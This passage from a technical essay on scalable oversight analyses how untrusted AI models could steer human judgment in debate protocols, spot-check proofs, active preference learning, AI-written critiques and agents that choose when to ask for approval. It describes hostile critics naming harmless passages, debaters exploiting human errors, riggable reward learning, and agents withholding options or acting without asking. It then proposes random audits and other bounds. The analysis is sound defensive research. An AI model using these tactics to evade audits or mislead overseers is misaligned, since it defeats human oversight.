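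If someone else supplies the sub-questions, the sensitivity limit restricts Alice a good deal. Suppose a trusted source lists the 99 papers, and similar lists exist at each of the three levels. Alice can only mark each item yes or no. A limit of ρ = 4 forces her to give the same answer for at least 66 items, and the program draws from those. Each item's chance of being drawn rises from 1/99 to at most 1/66, a factor of 1.5 per level and about 3.4 over three levels. If the human would get a share ε = 0.001 of all the bottom questions wrong, then at most about 0.34% of their answers to the questions drawn will be wrong.

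The overseer can now separate true claims from false ones by counting how many debates Alice loses. If the claim is false, the program reaches a lie in at least 1/64 of debates, or 1.56%. The human misjudges at most 0.34% of debates, so at least 1.22% expose a lie. If the claim is true and Alice is honest, at most 0.34% appear to expose one. If the overseer runs 2,000 debates and rejects the claim when Alice loses 15 or more, the chance of a wrong verdict is below 2% in both cases. Rejecting the claim after a single loss would be a mistake, because human errors alone could make an honest Alice lose almost seven of the 2,000 debates on average.

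Such lists may exist for questions like whether clinical trials support a drug, but they are less likely to exist for new research, where part of the difficulty is deciding what to ask.

### Spot checks without a debate

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaces the two debaters with a single untrusted model, the prover. The prover runs a long procedure that includes many questions to an oracle, such as human judgment, and reports the result. The overseer knows the procedure but lacks the resources to run it. The aim is to find how few of the answers people need to check.

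Chen and colleagues assume that the procedure is robust, meaning that its output stays the same even if a small share θ of the answers is wrong. (They call this share ε, but it is different from the error share.) The output can then be wrong only if more than a share θ of the answers is wrong. In that case, if people check 2/θ answers at random, the chance that they find no wrong answers is at most e⁻², or about 14%. For θ = 5%, they check 40 answers, whether the procedure asks a thousand questions or a million.

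Robustness is closely related to stability. Li and colleagues point out that it limits the sensitivity to roughly 1/θ. In the example where 66 of 99 papers are supporting, it takes 17 changes to reverse the result, so drawing from all 99 papers finds a lie at least 17% of the time. Bob's weighted draw raises this to 26% by ignoring the papers that Alice does not rely on.

Spot checks become harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the procedure first asks whether each clause of a contract is unusual, then asks follow-up questions about the unusual ones. To check follow-up question 40, the overseer needs the prover to say what that question was, because it depends on hundreds of earlier answers. An ordinary proof that tolerates a few errors shows only that some record of answers close to the true one leads to the stated question, and there may be many such records. After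 learning which number the overseer wants to check, the prover could change an earlier answer or two to shift the numbering, so that question 40 becomes one with a convenient answer.

To prevent this, the prover must send a checksum of each stage's record, a summary computed from the whole record, before the checks begin. The method comes from error-correcting codes and ensures that no two records close to the true one have the same checksum. At most one of these nearby records then matches what the prover sent, so the follow-up questions are fixed before the prover learns where the overseer will look. The number of checks grows roughly in proportion to the number of stages.

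In a cryptographic alternative, the prover commits to the whole list of questions and answers with a hash, and finding another list with the same hash is practically impossible. The prover also proves that the procedure gives the reported output with those answers. The overseer then needs only about 2/θ checks, however many stages there are, but the guarantee covers only provers with limited computing power.

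The prover can still falsify up to a share θ of the answers before it sends the checksums, and so change which questions come later. The definition of robustness therefore requires the output to stay the same after any such falsification and the changes it causes in later questions. This is a much stronger condition than tolerating a few wrong answers to a fixed list of questions.

The overseer has more control over the questions than in the protocol of Li and colleagues, because the overseer's procedure determines them and the prover can neither invent new ones nor choose which ones people check. But the overseer has to know in advance how to do the task step by step, and Chen and colleagues list as an open problem what to do when nobody can write such a procedure. The prover also keeps some influence through the material under review. In Chen and colleagues' example, people judge passages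 from a long legal contract written by a model, which can write passages whose flaws people tend to miss.

The protocol also treats human answers as correct. The checks compare the prover's answers with people's answers, so they can't detect an error that both share. Such errors can make a robust procedure fail even when the error share ε is small, because ε is a share of the baseline μ, whereas θ is a share of the questions in one particular procedure, and the errors could all fall on those questions. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or asking several people, which would help with random errors but much less with shared ones.

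Not every procedure can be robust, and Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no protocol of this kind works for all procedures that use an oracle. If the output depends on every answer being right, the overseer has to check them all, which is the same problem as finding a single flaw.

If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, one check is enough, even for a procedure that is not robust. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers. If any answer is wrong, the second polynomial differs from the correct one. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a check at a random point will almost certainly reveal the error. However, human judgment is not known to have any structure that would allow this.

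### Letting a debater overrule the human

Irving's proposal, which he set out in a post for UK AISI, deals directly with human errors. Before the debate, Bob chooses a classifier R that marks some questions as rejected. Whenever the debate puts a rejected question to the human, Bob may replace the answer with any other. The only restriction is that R may reject at most an ε-share of questions:

Pr[R(x) = 1] ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

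This rule stops Alice from hiding a flaw where people will accept it. An honest Bob who knows the error set can reject exactly the questions in it and give the right answers himself. When Alice leads the debate to 91, Bob overrules the human and wins.

A dishonest Bob can use the rule to replace right answers with wrong ones. Irving concludes that, with unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to errors on an ε-share of questions. A truthful Alice may need somewhat more, because people may already answer up to an ε-share of questions wrongly and Bob can falsify another ε-share. An argument that survives errors on any 2ε of the baseline withstands both. The rule therefore doesn't restrict steering, but requires Alice to have an argument that holds up despite it.

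R would have to cover every possible question, so Bob can't write it down. Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, as the classifier. The overseer asks Cliff whether he rejects each question and resets him to the saved state after every answer, so he can't change his standards during the debate. To check that Cliff doesn't reject too much, the overseer draws questions from μ and counts his rejections. With a limit of 0.1%, for example, 10,000 draws should produce about ten rejections at most. Cliff answers these questions instead of a human, so the check takes little human time.

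However, Cliff must work out which questions to reject before the debates happen, which could be very hard. Irving considered building Cliff up gradually during the debate but did not see how, because different branches of the argument can lead to overlapping questions. For debaters with limited computing power, the protocol could at best protect against error sets that have an efficient description.

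The choice of μ is a more basic difficulty. If μ is the distribution of questions that people normally receive, a dishonest Bob could reject all the unusual questions that arise in debates and stay well within his limit. Dai gives the extreme example of a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops (the halting problem), in which Bob can overrule every relevant answer. Alice then has little chance unless she can prove the answer herself.

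Dai's objection assumes that Bob chooses R after he learns the debate's topic, and Dai asked whether that was right. The order matters a great deal. Suppose there are a million equally likely questions, split evenly among 5,000 topics, and Bob may reject 1,000 of them. If he knows the topic, he can reject all 200 questions about it. If he has to choose R before a trusted program draws the topic, he can reject more than half of the questions on at most nine topics, so his chance of dominating the debate is below 0.2%. An honest Bob would lose nothing in principle by choosing R first, because the human errors he wants to correct are the same whatever the topic.

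The same calculation applies to human errors, which can also dominate fewer than ten of the topics. But this protection disappears if a model influences the topic, for example by deciding which research to do, because it can then choose one of the few topics on which people are mostly wrong. Even an honest Bob would have to rely on Cliff having foreseen those errors.

### True points chosen for their effect

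A debater might also mislead people without lying. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study debaters who win honestly but choose among the winning arguments for their own reasons. In their example, a debater can prove that a bridge is unsafe while selecting evidence that suggests poor maintenance is the cause, even though the judge never asked about the cause.

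They analyse a debate about a random computation. Alice reports the probability of each step, and Bob can challenge any report. Alice shifts every report slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact she wants to convey. In the most favourable case their theorems cover, a shift of less than 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, changes her chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. The information she conveys grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until she has revealed a sizeable part of the hidden fact. With a shift of that size, this takes several million steps, ignoring constants.

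Holland and colleagues partly address this by letting Bob challenge the average deviation over the last W reports. This exposes shifts about √W times smaller than checking a single report can, but the judge has to examine more of the record.

The result is only indirect evidence about steering towards human errors, because it measures how much the judge could learn about a side issue, and the model of the judge has no systematic mistakes to exploit. Still, it shows that debaters can have choices that the rules do not control even when the verdict is correct. A debater could use these choices to select true points that people tend to misread, and the verdict on the bridge would not reveal that the judge had formed a false belief about its maintenance.

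### Combining robust rules with large batches

An overseer can get a useful guarantee by combining a robust rule with spot checks and the earlier bound on large batches. In the earlier example, a trusted program draws 20,000 questions from μ, of which people would misjudge 1%. Even a model with 60 bits of influence over the batch has almost no chance of raising that share above 2%.

The model now predicts how people would answer all 20,000 questions and sends the full list. Only then does the program draw 230 of them at random for people to answer. If more than 2% of the predictions are wrong, the chance that all 230 match is at most

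0.98²³⁰ ≈ 1%.

A list that passes the test therefore differs from people's answers on at most 2% of the questions, except with a probability of about 1%. People's answers differ from the truth on at most another 2%, so a majority-vote verdict is correct whenever the true share of yes answers in the batch is above 54% or below 46%. People answer 230 questions instead of 20,000.

The model has to predict the answers humans would give, including their mistakes. If it gave the true answers, it would disagree with people on about 1% of the questions and pass the test only about 10% of the time. An overseer who prefers true answers would have to allow some mismatches and check more questions.

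The guarantee has the same limits as its parts. The method suits questions about proportions, such as whether most of a large set of results would hold up, but it would almost certainly miss one backdoor in a million lines of code.

For claims that depend on every step being correct, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest in their paper on prover-estimator debate that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate only the parts that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Software can check every step of a proof, so nobody has to point to the flaw. People would still have to judge whether the proved statement is the one they care about, and a mistake in that judgment could make the whole argument fail.

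## Where do the bounds fail in active learning, AI-written critiques and agents that ask for approval?

The debate protocols with guarantees are mainly theoretical, but three procedures already in use let AI models influence which questions people answer. Some training methods ask people to compare the answers on which reward models disagree. AI-written critiques direct a reviewer's attention to particular passages. Agents that carry out long tasks decide when to ask a user for clarification or approval. How far a model can steer these procedures depends on who writes the question, where trusted randomness enters and how many bits of choice the model has, which together determine the density ratio.

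### Asking about disagreements

Active learning means choosing which examples people label instead of having them label a random sample. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. People watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds each and usually picked the better one within three to five seconds. Three reward models, trained on different samples of these answers, predicted which clip a person would prefer. The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

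Keeping a tenth of the candidates makes any pair at most ten times as likely as in a random draw, as with a 0.1-quantilizer. If people misjudge 0.1% of random pairs, they misjudge at most 1% of the selected ones on average. But the system in training produced the clips, so it also determined what a random pair looked like. If it learned behaviour that looks good for only two seconds, misleading pairs could become common before any selection.

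More recent methods select from the model's own answers in a similar way. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team trained a language model with nine billion parameters. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and a hundred small networks predict which answer a person would prefer in each of the 120 possible pairs. The program then requests a comparison of the pair on which the predictions vary most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched the result of 200,000 comparisons between random answers from the original model. A larger AI model made the comparisons in place of human raters, so the reduction may differ with real people.

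Picking one of 120 pairs takes 6.9 bits. The program always picks the top-scoring pair, so only the size of the pool limits the density ratio. By the union bound, an error share of 0.1% among random pairs can rise to 12% among the selected ones. Asghari and colleagues suggest extending the method to choose prompts too. With 200,000 prompts, the pool would grow to 24 million pairs, and an error share of 0.1% would mean 24,000 bad pairs, enough to fill all 20,000 questions.

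*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a Google process that selects from even larger pools to find ads that break the company's rules. A language model labels the ads, and experts then review similar ads that received different labels. One task used about 650 expert-labelled ads. Selecting 650 ads from a pool of 100 billion, a size the process can handle, would allow a density ratio of about 150 million, or 27 bits. In practice, the share of rule-breaking ads rose from about 5% in crowdsourced data to about 40% in the selected data, so at least some ads became eight times as common.

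Crowd workers often disagreed with the experts about the selected ads. Krause and Chang measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between crowd workers and experts was 0.59 on the simpler task and 0.41 on the harder one, compared with 0.81 and 0.78 among experts. If everyone marked 40% of the ads as rule-breaking, crowd workers disagreed with experts on about 20% of the ads in the simpler task and 28% in the harder one, while experts disagreed with each other on about 9% and 11%. There are no matching figures for randomly chosen ads, so it is unclear how much of this disagreement the selection caused.

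Selecting ambiguous questions can raise the error rate even if no model is hostile. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking about near-ties because they are the most ambiguous pairs. Suppose the quality of the longer answer minus that of the shorter one is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and people overrate the longer answer by 0.01. They choose wrongly only when the shorter answer is better by less than 0.01, which happens in 0.5% of random pairs but in 25% of pairs that differ by less than 0.02. Asking only about these closer pairs makes each of them 50 times as likely to be asked about, and the error rate also rises 50-fold, which is the most the density-ratio bound allows. Each mistake does little harm because the answers are almost equally good, but every mistake favours the longer answer, so the reward model will learn to favour length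 too.

### Choosing what to learn from

Someone who can add examples to the pool can also draw an active learner's questions to them. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, planted examples near a classifier's decision boundary, where active learners usually choose their questions, and lowered its accuracy even when the labels were correct. Mixing in other selection rules defeated the attack with little loss of accuracy or speed. A small error share doesn't protect against such an attack, because it needs no wrong answers.

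*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) considers an adversary who can corrupt a fixed share of the data. If the learner requests only a few labels, the adversary can direct all of the corruption at those. Human errors can likewise be concentrated among the few questions an active learner selects. For each prediction, the paper's learner reports how much corruption the prediction could withstand and still be right. This guarantee requires the correct rule to belong to a known class of rules, which would be hard to establish for human preferences.

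A learner can also gain influence by choosing whom to ask. In an example from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), a child wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor, and will accept whatever either parent says. Bankers earn reward more easily. If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask. The paper calls such a learning process riggable, because the agent can push it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

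A child who chooses which parent to ask has only one bit of choice, and the density ratio relative to a coin toss is 2. That choice can still decide the outcome when the parents would answer differently, even if neither is wrong. An AI system that influences which raters judge its work could decide the outcome in the same way if the raters sincerely disagree.

A process is unriggable if nothing the agent does can change the reward function it will end up with on average. The agent can still manipulate such a process. In another of the team's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess. The agent normally earns a reward if its own side wins, but before the toss it can choose to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. Whichever it chooses, the chance that it will be rewarded for a White victory is one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will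 choose to be rewarded for its opponent's win, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

The stronger condition, uninfluenceability, requires the reward function to depend only on facts outside the agent's control. The child's process would meet this condition if a trusted coin toss determined which parent the child asked. The equivalent for human raters is a trusted program that assigns them at random.

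### The price of random comparisons

Choosing pairs at random removes the model's influence over selection, but the resulting loss in performance varies a great deal between experiments. Christiano and colleagues found that selecting for disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four language models of up to seven billion parameters and found that an active method had almost no advantage over random pairs, even though each of its rounds took about 20 times as long. The active method did make one model, Gemma-2B, less likely to lose general ability during training.

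*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit from choosing pairs with a big predicted difference in quality. Its program chooses from the answers of 30 models, which form 435 possible pairs per prompt. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 of these comparisons gave better results than fine-tuning on 60,000 random ones. Three established active methods, including one that picks the most uncertain pair, did worse than random selection for fine-tuning. Choosing pairs with large differences should also reduce the effect of biases such as the one towards length, because they matter most in near-ties.

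AI judges supplied the labels in both of these 2026 studies. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports a small test with six people, who each answered 100 questions about a maze task. Random questions worked slightly better than questions selected for disagreement when the researchers used each person's answers separately, and slightly worse when they pooled the answers.

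Even with random pairs, the model in training still writes the answers. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from a reference model. In the method from Asghari and colleagues, the reference is a moving average of the model's own past versions, so the penalty slows the drift without limiting how far it can go. The density ratio between the new model's answers and the original model's can even be infinite, because the program draws each token (a word or part of a word) from the model's five most likely options. If the new model uses one token outside the original model's top five, the original could never have produced that answer.

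A fairly small change would restore a bound. A frozen copy of the original model would write the 16 answers, and the program would pick at random from the 12 most uncertain of their 120 possible pairs. No pair would then be more than ten times as likely to be picked as in a random draw from all 120, however the reward models score them. If 0.1% of randomly drawn pairs were bad, at most 1% of the selected pairs would be bad on average.

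The drawback is that people no longer judge the new model's answers. The DeepMind team needed 200,000 comparisons when it used the original model's answers, which gives a rough upper limit on the extra work. At 30 seconds each, the additional 180,000 comparisons would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of work for one person. The reward model would also have to rate answers unlike the ones people had judged, which can go wrong. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training in 2017, their system for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies.

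A compromise would keep some of the new model's answers. Let *p* be an answer's probability under the new model and *q* its probability under the frozen one. The program draws an answer from the new model and keeps it with probability min(1, 3q/p). Otherwise, it substitutes a random answer from the frozen model. The new model contributes at most 3*q* to any answer's probability, and the frozen model contributes at most *q*. No answer therefore becomes more than four times as likely as under the frozen model, and no random pair of answers becomes more than 16 times as likely.

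This compromise is practical only for short answers. In the earlier example of a 100-word text in which each word is 10% more likely, *p* would be about 13,800 times *q*, and the program would keep the answer only once in 4,600 tries.

If both changes are too expensive, the overseer can at least reserve 10% of the 20,000 comparisons for random answers from the frozen model. This takes about 17 hours and shows whether the reward model still agrees with people about ordinary answers, but it puts no limit on how many of the other comparisons are bad.

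### Critiques that point to a passage

An AI-written critique tells a reviewer where a piece of work may be flawed. Asghari and colleagues suggest that when answers become too complex for people to compare directly, people could check an AI-written explanation of why one is better. This kind of help had mixed effects on accuracy in the experiments described earlier. Debate made human judges more accurate, but GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up did not help the people in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment. GPT-4 had no reason to mislead anyone, so that result is weak evidence about the effect of a hostile critic.

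Suppose a model writes 1,000 lines of code, a trusted program divides them into 50 passages, and a reviewer has time to read ten. If only one passage contains a flaw, ten random passages include it 20% of the time. If an AI critic picks the ten instead, an honest critic that knows where the flaw is can raise the chance to 100%, while a hostile one can lower it to zero by naming ten harmless passages.

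Naming one of the fifty passages takes 5.6 bits, and naming ten takes about 33. The density ratio is at most 5, much lower than 33 bits would suggest, because the reviewer reads ten different passages, so each makes up a tenth of what they read, compared with a fiftieth of the whole. The critic's comments have no such limit, because they are part of what the reviewer sees and the critic can write anything. A comment might give a plausible but false reason why a flaw is harmless.

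The ratio of 5 also doesn't account for how the 50 passages were written, and another untrusted model wrote them. If that model put flaws that people miss in five of them, the error share across all 50 is 10%. A critic that names those five raises the error share to 50% of the passages the reviewer reads.

The overseer can limit this by letting the critic choose only half of the passages the reviewer reads. The critic names five passages, and the trusted program draws five more at random from the other 45. An honest critic can still point the reviewer to the flaw. If a hostile critic leaves the flawed passage out of its five, the reviewer still has a 5/45, or 11%, chance of reading it. If five of those 45 passages contain flaws, the chance of reading at least one of them is 46%.

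The program could limit the comments' influence by mixing the ten passages together and showing them without comments at first. After recording a judgment on each passage, the reviewer would read the comments and could add flaws to the list but not remove any. A misleading comment could then cause a false alarm, but it could not make the reviewer drop a flaw they had already found.

Splitting the reading between the critic's passages and random ones takes no extra time, but it halves the number of passages the critic can name. Keeping all ten of the critic's passages and adding five random ones would take 15 more minutes per review, at three minutes a passage.

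A partial review can do further harm if developers use it for training. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* warns that a reward model trained on flawed judgments can learn to approve subtly incorrect work. It also calls for research on how reward models learn when human judges see only part of an output.

### Agents that decide when to ask

According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* page, Anthropic's coding agent needs permission to run shell commands, edit files or read files outside its starting directory, unless the user has turned on automatic approval. The product's rules determine when Claude Code has to ask for permission, although the model writes the command. The model can also ask for clarification, and it chooses both when to ask and how to word the question.

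Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why Claude Code stopped work in a sample of 500,000 turns. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Other reasons included clarifying a vague request (13%) and asking for approval (11%). Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted it in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%.

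As users gain experience, they rely more on Claude to decide when to ask. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Claude asks more questions on hard tasks. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

An agent has a lot of choice in when to ask for approval. If it takes 200 actions and can stop to ask before up to three of them, it has about 1.3 million possible patterns of stops, or about 20 bits of choice, not counting how it words the questions. The process uses no trusted randomness, and the density ratio has no limit because the agent can ask any question.

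Even limiting the ratio would not be enough, because an agent that never asks satisfies every limit on the questions it asks. Suppose the user would reject four of the 200 actions. The agent can ask three sensible questions about the other 196, receive three correct answers and carry out all four bad actions without asking.

An agent can also withhold an option. Suppose customers' passwords could be stored by a secure method or an outdated one, and the agent asks only whether to use the outdated method or store them as plain text. The user correctly prefers the outdated method, so the question is not in the error set. As with the child choosing a parent, a truthful answer still produces the result the agent was steering toward.

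To limit what an agent can withhold, a trusted program has to make some of the decisions about when the user looks. It could pause a random 2% of actions just before they take effect and show the user the action itself rather than the agent's summary. The agent must not be able to predict which actions the program will pick. If the user recognises a bad action 90% of the time, the chance of catching at least one of four is

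1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.9)⁴ ≈ 7%.

With 50 bad actions, the chance of detection is 60%, so random audits are much better at finding repeated misbehaviour than a single bad act. The program also needs a sensible definition of an action, because if an hour's work could count as one command, it would have only one chance of being audited.

A 2% audit would miss a single irreversible action about 98% of the time, so the program should always ask the overseer about such actions. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API appear irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions for this estimate, but an overseer should use a trusted list of irreversible commands rather than rely on the agent to identify them.

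These audits would take a moderate amount of time. In a separate study of coding agents, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If the agent takes 100 actions an hour, each week would bring about 40 random audits and 16 irreversible actions to review. At a minute each, these reviews would take 56 minutes, or just under 5% of the 20 hours, while reviewing all 2,000 actions would take 33 hours. Anthropic argues against requiring approval for every action because this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer.

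The table compares the three procedures, using the figures from these examples.

| | Active selection | AI-written critiques | Agents that ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the question | The model in training writes both answers | One model writes the work, another the comments | The agent |
| Trusted randomness | Random order of prompts | None | None |
| Bits the model controls | 6.9 to pick a pair, plus the text of the answers | 33 to pick ten passages, plus the comments | 20 for the timing, plus the wording |
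| Density ratio | 120 within the model's own answers; no limit compared with the original model's | 5 for the passages; no limit for the comments | No limit, and silence is free |
| Smallest change | A frozen model writes the answers; random pick from the top 12 pairs | Half the passages at random; comments shown last | Audit 2% of actions at random and all irreversible ones |
| Cost in human time | Up to 1,500 hours per training run | None, or 15 minutes per review to keep all the critic's passages | About an hour a week per user |
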